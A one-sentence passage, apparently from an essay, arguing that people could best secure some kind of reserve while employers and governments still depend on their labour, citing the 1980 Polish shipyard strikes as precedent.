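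People would have the best chance of getting such a reserve while employers and governments still need their work, because they could strike for it, as Polish shipyard workers did for an independent union in 1980.
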